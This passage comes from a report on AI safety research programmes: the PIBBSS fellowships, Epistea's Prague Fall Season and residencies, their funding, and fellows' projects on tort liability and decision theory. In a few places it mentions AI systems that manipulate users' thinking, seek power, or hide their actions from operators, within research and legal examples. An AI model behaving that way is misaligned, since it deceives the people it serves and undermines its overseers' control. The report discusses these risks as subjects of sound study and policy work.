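To connect the two theories, the team treated each possible history of the system as a path through its states. They assigned probabilities to sets of paths and a value to every complete path, then used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to calculate how desirable an event is. If an event p can come about in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, then

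Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability that p comes about in the first way, given that it comes about at all. If an event has an 80% chance of happening in a way worth 10 and a 20% chance of happening in a way worth nothing, its desirability is 8. (The team's post has the conditional probability the other way round, P(p | p₁), which is presumably a slip, since that probability is always 1.)

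The team did not get as far as a proof, because they first had to decide what counts as an action. They saw three possibilities. An agent might choose between sets of future paths, choose the rules by which the system changes, or be part of the system itself, so that its design is one of the starting conditions. They did not know whether the three would lead to the same choices.

Flint requires the target to be small, but it was unclear how to define this. A natural definition is that the system is unlikely to end up there, but the target is no longer unlikely once an observer knows that a capable agent is aiming for it. A reader suggested measuring how likely the target would be without an agent. The team replied that it can be hard to say in a principled way what would happen then. Another reader proposed using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because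 in a continuous space the value of entropy depends on how one chooses to describe the space.

A few weeks of work had produced a precise question, some of the mathematics for answering it and a clear account of the obstacles. Two alignment researchers would probably not have got there as quickly without specialists in decision theory. It is much less clear whether the theorem would make any AI system safer.

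Less is public about the other projects. The organisers were particularly excited about one on how brains shape their own rewards and another on how well people could resist AI systems that try to corrupt or manipulate their thinking.

### How the organisers judged the summer

The organisers believed at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They thought 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and expected some of them to make useful contributions later. The summer also led to three to five long-term collaborations.

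The figure for exposure is easy to believe but not very informative. Sixteen fellows started with little or no technical knowledge of AI risk, then spent six weeks reading about it, went to two retreats and did research on it for 12 weeks. Most of them would be expected to learn a good deal. The estimate of research progress would be more informative, but the organisers did not define "interesting progress", and the people judging it had chosen the fellows and projects and were applying for money to run the programme again. Their range for the share is also wide, from under a third to a half.

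The mentors' survey is better evidence, because the mentors were reporting on their own time. Ten of the 14 replied. Eight, a majority even of all 14, said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those said it was better. The mentors said they had mainly gained new perspectives on their research, contacts and possible collaborators, and results from the project itself. The survey can't show that their comparison was right, but experienced researchers who think supervising is worthwhile are more likely to do it again.

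The claim that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 of the fellows is the hardest to check. The organisers based it largely on how little contact many of the fellows had had with AI risk beforehand, which doesn't show what they would have done without the programme. They had all applied for a fellowship on AI alignment, so some would probably have found another way into the field.

A comparison group would help, such as the roughly 20 people PIBBSS interviewed who did not become fellows. If someone contacted both groups two years later and found eight fellows and five of the others working on AI risk, the fellowship might have made the difference for three people, but the gap could also easily be due to chance in such small groups, or to the fellows having been more promising or more committed to begin with, which is presumably why PIBBSS chose them. In a fairer test, the organisers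 would draw lots among applicants they found equally good, and combine the results of several summers.

Without a comparison, organisers can still report reliably on whether good candidates applied, whether mentors were satisfied and which parts of the programme caused trouble. They can also count what fellows do afterwards, which was what Hubinger wanted to know. The organisers had feared that people from such varied fields would not commit to alignment. They said this fear had not been confirmed, but that it was largely too early to tell. Some fellows had changed their research direction or taken new jobs. Three were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, and one was organising a workshop for the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computers and other artificial systems. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024), an account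 of the following year's fellowship, reports that the workshop produced several promising contacts.

The public evidence does not show how many of the 2022 fellows stayed in the field. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, an outside funder credits the organisation with a decent record of helping experienced academics from other fields develop new approaches to AI safety. However, at least two of the three people named as examples, Martín Soto and Gabriel Weil, were fellows in 2023. The call for the Cape Town fellowship mentions past fellows at Anthropic, Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, but gives no numbers or years.

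### Too little on paper

The organisers were franker about what had gone wrong, and these admissions are easier to trust than the reported successes because the organisers had little to gain by exaggerating their failures. They thought the most important failing was that fellows had written up too little of their progress by the end of the summer. When a forum reader asked why they had not linked to the projects they praised, they answered that much of the work was still unpublished. Some fellows had sent papers to journals or conferences, some wanted to develop their ideas further, and others were checking whether publication could do harm. A few projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's own research.

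They blamed academic incentives for part of the problem. Doctoral students need papers, which can take many months to write and get through review. A forum post takes less time and lets other alignment researchers criticise the idea at once, but does little for an academic career. University commitments could also reduce the time fellows had for their projects or influence which topics they chose. Such conflicts come with recruiting people who have careers elsewhere. PIBBSS planned to look more closely at them when choosing fellows and to encourage fellows to publish unfinished work along the way.

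The teaching of machine learning was too weak for some projects. Work on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds went fairly well, and about half of the projects gained momentum. The organisers thought this was because the questions resembled ones that philosophers and scientists already ask in their own fields, so fellows and mentors could use the same vocabulary.

Projects on prosaic alignment were harder because fellows first had to connect their own field to machine learning. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about neural networks has to establish which features of evolution correspond to which features of training, and often nobody has worked that out. Mentors were less excited about these projects afterwards, and the projects that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew some machine learning. This is awkward for the idea behind PIBBSS, because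 outside expertise transferred most easily to conceptual questions, whose effect on the safety of real systems is mostly indirect, and least easily to the kind of AI that companies were building. The organisers still thought prosaic projects were worth pursuing and planned to add lessons on machine learning algorithms and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

Fellows with little research experience had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure. PIBBSS had asked for graduate-level experience or the equivalent but had made some exceptions, and intended to make fewer. The 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, and Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the work these fellows produced. PIBBSS also changed the programme that year, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from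 choosing more experienced people.

The fellowship recruited well in philosophy, physics and brain science but poorly in law, political theory and institutional economics, even though its call had listed legal theory and political economy as target fields. The organisers called this a missed opportunity.

They decided the fellowship was worth running again, and the call for applications to the second edition was also titled *What can we learn from biological and social systems*. Although they had succeeded in finding mentors, they were already considering whether some fellows could manage with less of a mentor's time, or with no mentor, by relying more on staff, one another and junior AI researchers.

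## The Prague Fall Season and its residencies, 2022 and 2023

In the autumn of 2022, just after the first PIBBSS fellowship ended, Epistea opened the first Prague Fall Season. People came for a few days to three months to work on their own projects, attend workshops and meet one another. Epistea counted 25 long-term residents and more than 300 visitors from abroad. For 2023 it planned a narrower season built around a residency for small teams working on rationality, the study and practice of reasoning well. AI safety researchers were welcome at both seasons, but Epistea did not design either as an AI safety research programme.

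### Why gather people for months?

Most of the organisers had recently run EAGxPrague, a weekend conference for people interested in effective altruism. They thought it was a shame that everyone went home so soon, so they decided to run a 12-week version. The idea of a season came from Elizabeth Garrett, who advised the team.

The organisers pointed out on the project's website, Prague Fall Season (2022), that big conferences in London and San Francisco already have some of this effect, because people arrange other meetings around them. But conferences are short, nobody explains clearly why visitors might stay on, and those who do get little support. A season has fixed dates, a shared office and a series of events, so each person has a reason to come when the others do.

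The dates matter because they affect how many people are in Prague at once. Suppose 50 people each spend two weeks of the year there. If they come at random times, about two of them are there on an average day. If they all come within the same 12 weeks, about eight are, which raises the number of possible pairs from one to 28. The extra pairs are useful only if those people have something to work on together, which is an argument for choosing a narrow subject, though Epistea began with a very broad one.

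A season also suits people who don't want to move, because they can spend part of the year among colleagues and the rest at home. The organisers hoped other cities would hold seasons at other times, perhaps with a couple of months in the San Francisco Bay Area in winter.

They described Prague as a second-tier hub, smaller than London or the Bay Area but as large as almost any on the continent. They estimated that about 20 people there worked full time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and that about a hundred belonged to the wider effective altruism and rationalist communities. Rationalists are people who try to improve their own reasoning, and many of them met through the website LessWrong. Living costs were fairly low, and citizens of many countries outside the EU could work independently in the Czech Republic for three months without a visa.

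One critic worried that funders might pay Prague to attract people from Berlin and Berlin to attract people from Prague, and gain little. The critic suspected that smaller hubs mostly attract people from nearby, plus a few short-term visitors without a hub of their own, which would be a better use of the money. The critic also suggested giving people without a hub priority for residencies. The leader of one small group far from any hub agreed, and had applied mainly to spend time in such a community. A defender of the season replied that the Prague community had existed for years but had done little to advertise itself, and that a movement concentrated in one place would be more exposed to that place's politics. Data on where residents came from and where they went afterwards could test the critic's concern, but Epistea does not appear to have published any.

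### Epistea and its house

Jan Kulveit, who suggested the ecology project for PIBBSS, founded Epistea in 2019 with a few collaborators to research and teach rationality. They held a workshop in Prague that summer to try out new teaching ideas. In their write-up, *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)*, they said that most teaching and research on rationality dealt with how one person can think clearly, and that they wanted to look at how groups form beliefs and coordinate. They planned more workshops for 2020, but the pandemic disrupted those plans and most of the original staff moved on.

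In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages money for projects without their own legal entity. She and Kulveit revived Epistea as an umbrella organisation, with Kotíková in charge. By May 2023, Epistea was running the season, its residency and a house called Fixed Point. It also supported PIBBSS, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), an AI safety research team in Prague. According to Epistea's list of services, this support included accounting, travel bookings, visa help and event staff.

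Fixed Point is in Vinohrady, a historic district near the centre of Prague. The local community had met in a teahouse since 2016, but it had outgrown the teahouse, which was also too small for a season. The new house had up to 50 desks on five floors, a common room for 60 people, two large kitchens, a garden, a small gym and a nap room. A guesthouse next door had ten beds. In mathematics, a fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. According to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point*, theorems about fixed points turn up in almost all the subjects that people in the house worked on.

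### The 2022 pilot

Residents could stay for up to three months between September and November 2022. Epistea offered them a stipend, a desk, a retreat near Prague and places at the season's events, and promised to reimburse travel, accommodation and other relocation costs. It suggested the residency to people who worked remotely and wanted a change of scenery, people who were starting a project or facing a big decision, and people who just wanted to spend the autumn among others with similar interests.

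These terms were much looser than those of the Swiss fellowship or PIBBSS. Epistea didn't ask residents to do a research project and didn't offer them a mentor. This avoided the mentor bottleneck, but it also made the residency better suited to people who already knew what they wanted to do. A newcomer to AI safety would have had to get advice from whoever was in the house.

Other people could apply to use a desk for up to two weeks. The organisers had hoped for a few hundred short visits and an average of 30 to 60 extra people staying longer. They reached the target for short visits, but the 25 residents fell a little short of the target for longer stays, unless some other visitors also stayed for a long time. Epistea later said that 350 people had visited the house during the season, which roughly fits the other figures.

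If 300 visitors had come evenly over the planned 12 weeks and stayed for a week each, about 25 would have been there at any time. Together with 25 residents, they would have taken every desk. The average visit was therefore unlikely to be much longer than a week, unless many visitors worked somewhere else. For most people, the season was probably more like a long conference than a residency.

Much less is known about what the residents did. Epistea's announcements for 2023 give the number of people who came in 2022 but don't list residents, projects or publications. One participant, who had since become a travelling researcher, called Fixed Point the best office they had ever been to, but wrote about the nearby park and cheap restaurants rather than the research. These sources don't show how many of the 25 worked on AI safety. ACS had recently started in Prague, and several other people in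 the local community worked on AI risk, so some AI safety research probably took place in the house. But the residency was also open to people working on other things, such as animal welfare or a career decision.

### Workshops on reasoning

The largest events of the 2022 season were four workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions. CFAR's call for applications gave these dates, the last of them provisional:

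- 29 September to 4 October
- 20 to 25 October
- 3 to 8 November
- 16 to 21 November

Each workshop was free and lasted four and a half days, in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. CFAR's techniques include double crux, which the PIBBSS fellows had practised that summer, and "goal factoring", in which people break an activity down into the goals it serves and look for better ways to reach them. CFAR had previously asked participants to start from their problems, but in Prague it planned to ask them what they wanted and how they could move towards it.

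These were CFAR's first standard workshops since the pandemic began. In *2022 Czech Workshops*, a short account for CFAR's website, Kingsley (2025) called them somewhat experimental and successful. He wrote that participants and staff had learned a lot and that the workshops had helped CFAR decide how to develop its programmes, but he gave no survey results. The workshops may well have helped people reason about AI safety, but they did not teach the subject.

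The call also led to an argument about safeguarding. CFAR had admitted that it once let a man assist at a programme for high school students even though many of its staff had found him manipulative and dismissive of ethical norms. One forum reader thought this and other failures should disqualify CFAR from running intensive residential retreats, and urged people not to go. Another agreed that CFAR had made very bad mistakes but still valued what they had learned at a workshop five years earlier. Kotíková, who organised the Prague workshops with John Steidley, replied that they knew about the mistakes and would reduce the risks as far as they reasonably could. She did not describe specific measures, and another reader asked whether there would be a code of conduct or someone appointed to handle concerns. This matters for residencies too, because people who live and work together have fewer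 places to go if something goes wrong.

### 2023: teams working on rationality

Epistea (2023) announced a second season from 1 September to 10 December, with some changes based on feedback and its own experience of the pilot. The season would focus on existential security (protection against existential risks), rationality, and epistemics (how people form and test their beliefs). Effective altruism in general, which had been part of the pilot, was no longer a main subject.

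The residency was narrower still, as teams were to work on rationality for individuals, groups or whole societies. It would run for ten weeks at Fixed Point, from 18 September to 25 November. Epistea first wanted six to ten teams of three to five people, or 18 to 50 residents in total. In its later call for applications, Epistea (2023) set a target of 20 to 30. Shortly before the season, it said it was preparing to welcome 30.

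| | 2022 residency | 2023 residency, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Length | up to three months | ten weeks |
| Residents | 25 | 20 to 30 |
| Format | individual stays | teams of three to five |
| Subject | broad | rationality and group reasoning |
| Minimum work on the project | none given | 20 hours a week |
| Mentors | none promised | seven tentatively agreed |
| Expected result | none given | a finished output or a major milestone |
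| Stipend and travel costs | promised | dependent on funding |

Epistea argued that research on rationality had slowed because the people who used to do it had turned to AI risk. It thought this was a mistake, partly because many of the problems that powerful AI might cause would depend on how clearly people could think, especially in groups. A group can reason badly even if each member reasons well. If ten people notice a possible flaw in a safety test and each assumes that somebody else has checked it, nobody checks it. Better methods for group reasoning might help AI companies and governments avoid such errors, but a ten-week residency had little influence over whether they adopted them.

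The suggested projects varied widely. One was geometric rationality, a group of ideas about judging options by a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. Suppose a bet is equally likely to multiply your savings by 1.5 or by 0.6. The ordinary average is 1.05, which makes the bet look worth taking, but someone who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. The geometric average, √0.9 ≈ 0.95, reflects this loss of about 5% per bet. A geometric average of everyone's satisfaction in a group falls sharply if one person gets almost nothing, so it favours compromises.

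Another suggestion, closer to AI safety, concerned two computer programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. If each program cooperates when it can prove that the other will, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both proofs can succeed, even though the reasoning looks circular. Epistea pointed to work that reaches cooperation without using the theorem. Such results could matter if AI systems ever have to make agreements with one another.

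More practical ideas included techniques for handling inner conflicts and an AI tool to help two people find the crux of a disagreement. Teams could also write a textbook, make videos or develop a workshop, so a successful project would not necessarily produce research.

Epistea compared the 2023 residency to PIBBSS and MATS but said it would focus on rationality "rather than AI alignment directly". It still welcomed projects that helped with both. AI safety research was therefore an optional and possibly small part of the residency. PIBBSS fellows worked at Fixed Point until shortly before the residents were due, so more AI safety research probably took place there that summer than in the autumn.

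### Fewer mentors per person, and half-time work

Epistea invited experts to help choose the research questions and then guide the teams. Its seven tentative mentors were Kulveit, Nora Ammann of PIBBSS, Anna Salamon, Gavin Leech, Eli Tyre, Damon Sasi and Raymond Douglas. With 30 residents, each mentor would have had about four, whereas PIBBSS had 14 mentors for 20 fellows in 2022. Teams make it easier to mentor more people, because a mentor can advise three to five in one conversation and the members can help each other between meetings. Residents could also get coaching from Tee Barnett and a group of trainee coaches. Applicants without a team could ask Epistea to suggest people to work with, and in exceptional cases someone could take part alone.

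Residents had to spend at least 20 hours a week on their projects, a minimum low enough to let them keep their jobs. Over ten weeks this comes to 200 hours, compared with about 480 for a full-time PIBBSS fellow over 12 weeks. A team of four working the minimum would have had 800 hours, enough for a short paper or a new workshop, although a new team would have to spend some of that time agreeing on what to do.

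Some readers doubted that anyone could tell whether the residency had worked. One wanted participants to show concretely that they had improved at something, and to check whether the same training helped other people. Otherwise a group might convince itself that its techniques worked. Others feared that demanding quick results would rule out the most valuable ideas. One defender suggested that good training makes a skill grow faster, for instance by 80% a year instead of 15%.

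At those rates, the trained person would be only about 9% better than the other after ten weeks, which would be hard to detect in a skill that is difficult to measure. After three years, the trained person would be nearly four times as good. The percentages are invented, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. Organisers still have to check for the benefits, and if these appear only after several years, they have to contact participants then.

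### Who would pay?

The 2022 residents were promised a stipend and their travel costs. Epistea invited applications for 2023 while it was still looking for money for travel, housing, staff and a small stipend. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to pay for part of the programme, but teams would have to apply to CFAR separately. Epistea asked people to apply even if they could not come without funding, and hoped to know more by late July. It extended the deadline from 17 to 24 July and planned to answer everyone by the beginning of August, about six weeks before the residency began. People with savings or a remote job could accept such an offer more easily than students.

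Epistea promised residents office space, daily lunches, administrative help and at least one retreat. It asked participants in the season to contribute to the cost of running Fixed Point, with discounts for those who could not afford it. Epistea was happy to host short-term visitors but offered them no travel money or other financial support.

In May 2023 Epistea had priced a desk at €880 a month, including lunch and snacks, as it moved from a subsidised office to paid membership. Guesthouse beds cost between €30 and €56 a day, according to Fixed Point. Two weeks in the dormitory with a desk would cost about €830, and ten weeks at a desk would cost about €2,000 before rent. Epistea said it had based the membership price on the monthly cost of the house. Letting all 50 desks at full price would bring in €44,000 a month, but Epistea planned to give discounts and was unlikely to fill every desk.

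The largest known grant to Epistea itself that year was $229,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It came through Lightspeed Grants, whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn. Epistea was to receive $40,000 first and $189,000 in a second payment. The total was worth about five months of full-price memberships for all 50 desks. The grant was for general support, so Epistea could have spent it on the season, the house or something else. Epistea also received money on behalf of ACS and PIBBSS, but that belonged to those projects, apart from any fees Epistea charged.

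### The fall in funding after FTX

FTX went bankrupt in early November 2022, during the first season. By that summer, its charitable foundation had reported more than $130 million in grants to causes including AI safety, pandemic preparedness and better reasoning. This was at least 16 times what the Long-Term Future Fund had expected to spend in all of 2021. Some organisations lost grants the foundation had promised, and others lost a funder they might have applied to later.

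AI Safety Camp, which met near Prague that October, never paid its stipends and blamed FTX's collapse. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure how much money it would have, and temporarily set aside roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. This probably made it harder for small organisations to find money, whether or not FTX had ever supported them.

Kotíková was directly affected through another project, the purchase of a castle and former hotel about an hour and a half from Prague's airport, which she led. It was to be an events venue. An FTX Foundation grant paid for it, and the sale went through a few weeks before the bankruptcy. She later said that she knew of no legal way to get the money back to FTX's customers, and that the project would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings. A separate organisation owned the castle, and a different Czech non-profit had received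 the grant. The purchase is not evidence that FTX paid for the season or for Fixed Point.

In its 2023 announcements, Epistea attributed the changes to the season to feedback and experience, and described paid membership as a more sustainable way to run the house. It did not blame FTX for the cost-sharing or the uncertain stipends, but FTX's collapse is still a plausible part of the explanation, given how quickly the terms became less generous. However, the pilot had been subsidised from the start, and Epistea might have had to ask visitors to pay eventually even if FTX had survived.

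### After 2023

Nearly all the records of the 2023 residency concern its preparations. Epistea does not appear to have published a list of the teams, a review of the programme or an account of what they produced. Some teams may have published work without mentioning the residency, and others may have developed workshops that produced few written records. The plans were well advanced, with seven mentors and 30 expected residents, but it is unclear how many people stayed for all ten weeks or whether anyone received a stipend.

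The 2023 Prague Fall Season was probably the last. Epistea does not appear to have announced one for 2024 or any later year, or to have explained why the season stopped. Epistea still described itself on its EA Forum profile as the operator of Fixed Point and the season, but the profile has no date and may be old.

What happened to Fixed Point is even less clear. In May 2023 Epistea promised only to keep the house open for the rest of that year, and said it was looking for long-term funding. It has not announced that the house closed. The house may have closed, continued as an ordinary shared office or passed to one of the projects Epistea supported.

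Money is the most obvious possible reason the season ended. In 2023 Epistea had no institutional funding and relied on grants for particular projects and fees from the organisations it served. A season is awkward to fund this way because the organisers need a large building and staff before they know how many people will come. Between seasons they still have to pay for the building or find other tenants.

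A lack of events may also have played a part. People had come to Prague in 2022 partly for the four CFAR workshops, and Kingsley wrote in September 2025 that CFAR had not held another standard workshop in the country since. In the summer of 2023 Epistea was still looking for people to organise events, and two prospective visitors asked whether it had a calendar. Without a full programme, people have less reason to come at the same time, which was the point of the season. Both explanations fit the evidence, but nobody at Epistea has publicly confirmed either.

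At least part of Epistea's work continued after the season. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* lists a 2025 grant of $706,000 for ACS from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $306,000 in matching funds, with Epistea as the receiving charity. The grant was three times as large as the one Epistea had received for its own general support in 2023.

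## PIBBSS in Prague, summer 2023: living together and the research produced

The second PIBBSS fellowship ran from mid-June to mid-September 2023, ending just before Epistea's residents were due at Fixed Point. The 18 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then spent six weeks together in Prague. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, had made several changes since 2022, when fellows worked mostly apart and wrote up too little of their research.

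### Reports, a symposium and six weeks together

The organisers asked every fellow for reports at the start, middle and end of the programme. These covered the aim of the research, a plan, progress so far and a "theory of change", an explanation of how the work could reduce the risk from AI. Fellows also wrote a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and listed the likely reasons. Listing these in June gives a fellow a reason to test them early. For example, someone applying neuroscience to language models might write that the methods don't work on artificial networks. One fellow did find that methods from computational neuroscience didn't carry over exactly and that some might be useless.

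The fellowship closed with a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. It gave fellows a deadline and an audience, and let them present work without waiting for journal review, which had delayed some of the 2022 write-ups. But a talk usually leaves out details that other researchers need to check the work, so it doesn't replace a paper.

PIBBSS provided housing and desks in Prague for the whole cohort. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks there. Another worked with seven people they would not have worked with otherwise, five on research and two on engineering, and felt able to take research questions to about 30 new people. Nora and Dusan thought the time together helped the research and the fellows' motivation.

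| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 |
| Fellows per mentor | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Time together | two retreats, optional stay in Prague | two retreats, six weeks in Prague |
| Project reports | none | three per fellow |
| Final presentations | at a retreat | public symposium |

PIBBSS also chose more experienced fellows, typically people near the end of a doctorate or already working as postdoctoral researchers. Two other weaknesses from 2022 received less attention. The organisers had planned to teach more machine learning but did not mention this among the changes they made, and they still had more success with neuroscience, evolutionary theory and dynamical systems than with the social sciences.

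Two people shared the organising, which took the equivalent of about one and a half full-time posts, or about 60 hours a week. Outsiders helped to assess applications, build software to handle them and lead reading groups. At ERA in Cambridge, research managers spent up to four and a half hours a week on each fellow, which for 18 fellows would be 81 hours. PIBBSS could not have done that with its staff, who also had to arrange retreats and housing. The organisers met fellows occasionally, commented on drafts and used the three reports to see quickly who was stuck.

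### Fellows without mentors

Most of the 11 mentors supervised one fellow and some supervised two, while a handful of fellows had no mentor. If four of the 18 fellows had no mentor, the 11 mentors averaged about 1.3 fellows each, slightly fewer than in 2022. The higher ratio of fellows to mentors in 2023 doesn't mean mentors took on more work.

To work without a mentor, a fellow had to propose research that excited the organisers and show they could do it independently. Nora and Dusan called this a fairly high bar. They thought afterwards that the arrangement had worked well and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors. Four independent fellows would have needed about three more mentors, and PIBBSS had about three fewer than the year before.

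This is least helpful for the people who most need supervision. A postdoctoral researcher can plan a project and notice when it is failing, but an undergraduate often can't. Even an experienced scientist who is new to AI safety may choose a question that specialists have already answered, though reading groups, staff and other fellows can catch some of these mistakes. The organisers did not compare the results of fellows with and without mentors, and such a comparison would favour the independent fellows, since PIBBSS picked them for their ability to work alone.

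Experienced fellows also seem to need less of a mentor's time. One mentor said most meetings consisted of hearing what the fellow had found that week, encouraging him and offering contacts. Another gave very little guidance and received pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week. A third enjoyed having two people to discuss ideas with, because hardly anyone at the mentor's own university worked on AI alignment.

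Mentors were mostly elsewhere while the fellows were in Prague. Bringing fellows to one city gives them colleagues, but their mentors have jobs and families elsewhere. One mentor who visited for a week said that much of the value came from the visit and that more time there would have been even better. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so the comments show what a good match can look like but not how common good matches were.

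Fellows were generally satisfied. One said a concrete project had made it easier to learn how to experiment on language models, and the summer had shown them what full-time alignment research was like. The organisers were surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to work on AI risk, and believed the programme had led more fellows to move into the field than it had in 2022. Some went on to teach university courses on AI safety, and others joined organisations such as Apart or became PIBBSS research affiliates, but the organisers gave no numbers.

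### What the fellows wrote

Of the 18 fellows, 17 submitted written work. This was a clear improvement on 2022, although "written work" covers everything from research notes to a law review article. Erin Cooper, the only fellow who submitted none, worked on how to distinguish manipulative from honest communication by an AI system, and on when a user would be justified in trusting such a system.

The fellows worked on varied subjects. Sammy Martin wrote about how people might misuse very powerful AI, including in war. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulation in which artificial agents work out a community's rules by watching who obeys and who breaks them. George Deane and Giles Howdle together studied AI systems that come to see themselves as having intentions, and whether this could make them better at planning and more inclined to seek power. The four projects described next turned out very differently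 from one another.

### Gabriel Weil: making companies pay for near-disasters

Weil taught environmental and tort law at Touro University in New York and was the only lawyer in the cohort. PIBBSS had regretted recruiting so few people from law in 2022. Weil had known about AI risk for more than a decade but had seen it as a technical problem. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he found during the fellowship that people without legal training were discussing liability for AI but ignoring existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as injuring someone in a car accident.

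He asked whether the threat of lawsuits could make AI companies careful enough. A company earns money by releasing an AI system, but much of the possible harm falls on people who neither made it nor bought it. If the company has to pay for that harm, it has a financial reason to prevent it. But nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than a company and its insurers could pay.

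In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed making companies pay for risking an AI disaster before one happens. Courts can already add punitive damages to the compensation a victim receives. Under his proposal, a company whose AI caused limited harm but could have caused a disaster would also pay for having risked that disaster.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil imagined an AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, to 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that US regulators use, the total is $81 billion. If the system were likely to cause 100 smaller accidents that ended in lawsuits, splitting that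 total equally would add $810 million to the damages in each.

Weil wants the largest awards in cases where preventing the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely, rather than an equal split of the sum. Suppose one AI system misreads a medical scan and another hides its actions from its operator, and each injures one patient. Preventing the second kind of failure would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe, so the company responsible for the second system should pay more.

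The 80-page article took Weil about six months to research and write. He worked out which rules would give companies the right incentives, then compared them with US law. In a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he described two main gaps in the law. Victims usually have to prove that a company was negligent, and courts do not treat the decision to build a system as negligent in itself. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen.

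Courts could close the first gap by treating the development of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies would then face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for the resulting harm even if they had been careful. Weil thought the second gap would more likely need legislation. He also suggested requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems, so that a cautious insurer would have to agree before they released a system.

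The proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Weil agreed with a reader that it would not work well if companies expected few small accidents. Companies might also learn to prevent these without reducing the larger danger, so he put much weight on how closely the two are connected. He was less worried that juries would misjudge tiny probabilities, arguing that their errors would not matter much unless they were consistently too high or too low.

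Three other scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, thought tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). In his view, the advantage of liability is that the government does not need to know how to make an AI system safe, because the company, which knows more, has to work it out.

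Of the four projects, only Weil's has had a visible effect on politics. Open Philanthropy gave him a grant for further research, and he started a course on law and AI. In his *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), he strongly supported a Rhode Island bill on accidental harm from AI. According to the Rhode Island Legislature's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), the bill would have made developers liable to injured people who were not users of the system, unless the developers showed that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. This is milder than Weil's proposal, and the legislature's description does not include punitive damages for disasters that were risked but did not happen.

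Rhode Island legislators introduced another bill with the same aim in February 2026, which suggests that the first did not become law (LegiPlex, *Rhode Island House Bill H8052*, 2026). Gilrein (2026), on behalf of the technology industry group TechNet, objected that strict liability was unprecedented for AI development and would make the state a national outlier.

By the autumn of 2026, liability had powerful supporters. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks wanted to hold AI developers responsible under existing law. There is no sign that they got the idea from Weil, who disagrees with them that existing law is enough. Later that month, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to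 the law. The law professor Ryan Calo also doubted existing law. He said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that saw AI as socially useful were unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

The fellowship probably made a real difference to Weil's move into AI. He named it as the cause and described a specific gap it had helped him find. He had already begun to reconsider working on AI, though, so he might have got there more slowly without it. According to Harvard College (2026), he later joined the board of Principles of Intelligence, as PIBBSS is now called, but he had publicly credited the fellowship by April 2024.

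### Martín Soto: when should an agent ignore what it learns?

Soto worked on updateless decision theory, which concerns agents that choose a plan before they receive information and keep to it afterwards. Imagine that someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a coin. On tails, they ask you for $100. On heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they think you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth, on average, half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because paying was the better plan before the toss.

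The problem gets harder when the agent is uncertain about mathematics instead of a coin. The predictor might use a distant digit of π, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. The agent has to think to choose a good plan, but if it thinks for long enough it may work out the digit, and then paying looks pointless again. So the agent needs a rule for which of its own conclusions to ignore.

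Soto listed properties that a good rule should have and looked for an algorithm with all of them. He also tried to establish which properties are mathematically incompatible. A proof that two of them conflict can spare other researchers from looking for an algorithm with both. The algorithm he found had many of the properties but lacked some important ones, and he drew general conclusions from this about updateless theories.

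Nora and Dusan listed significant results in updateless decision theory among the summer's highlights, and an outside funder later named Soto as an example of the people PIBBSS had helped. The organisers did not specify the missing properties or describe any later use of the algorithm. The algorithm's influence is therefore much harder to judge than the influence of Weil's article, and any effect on the safety of real systems would be indirect.

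### Guillaume Corlouer: where does training get stuck?

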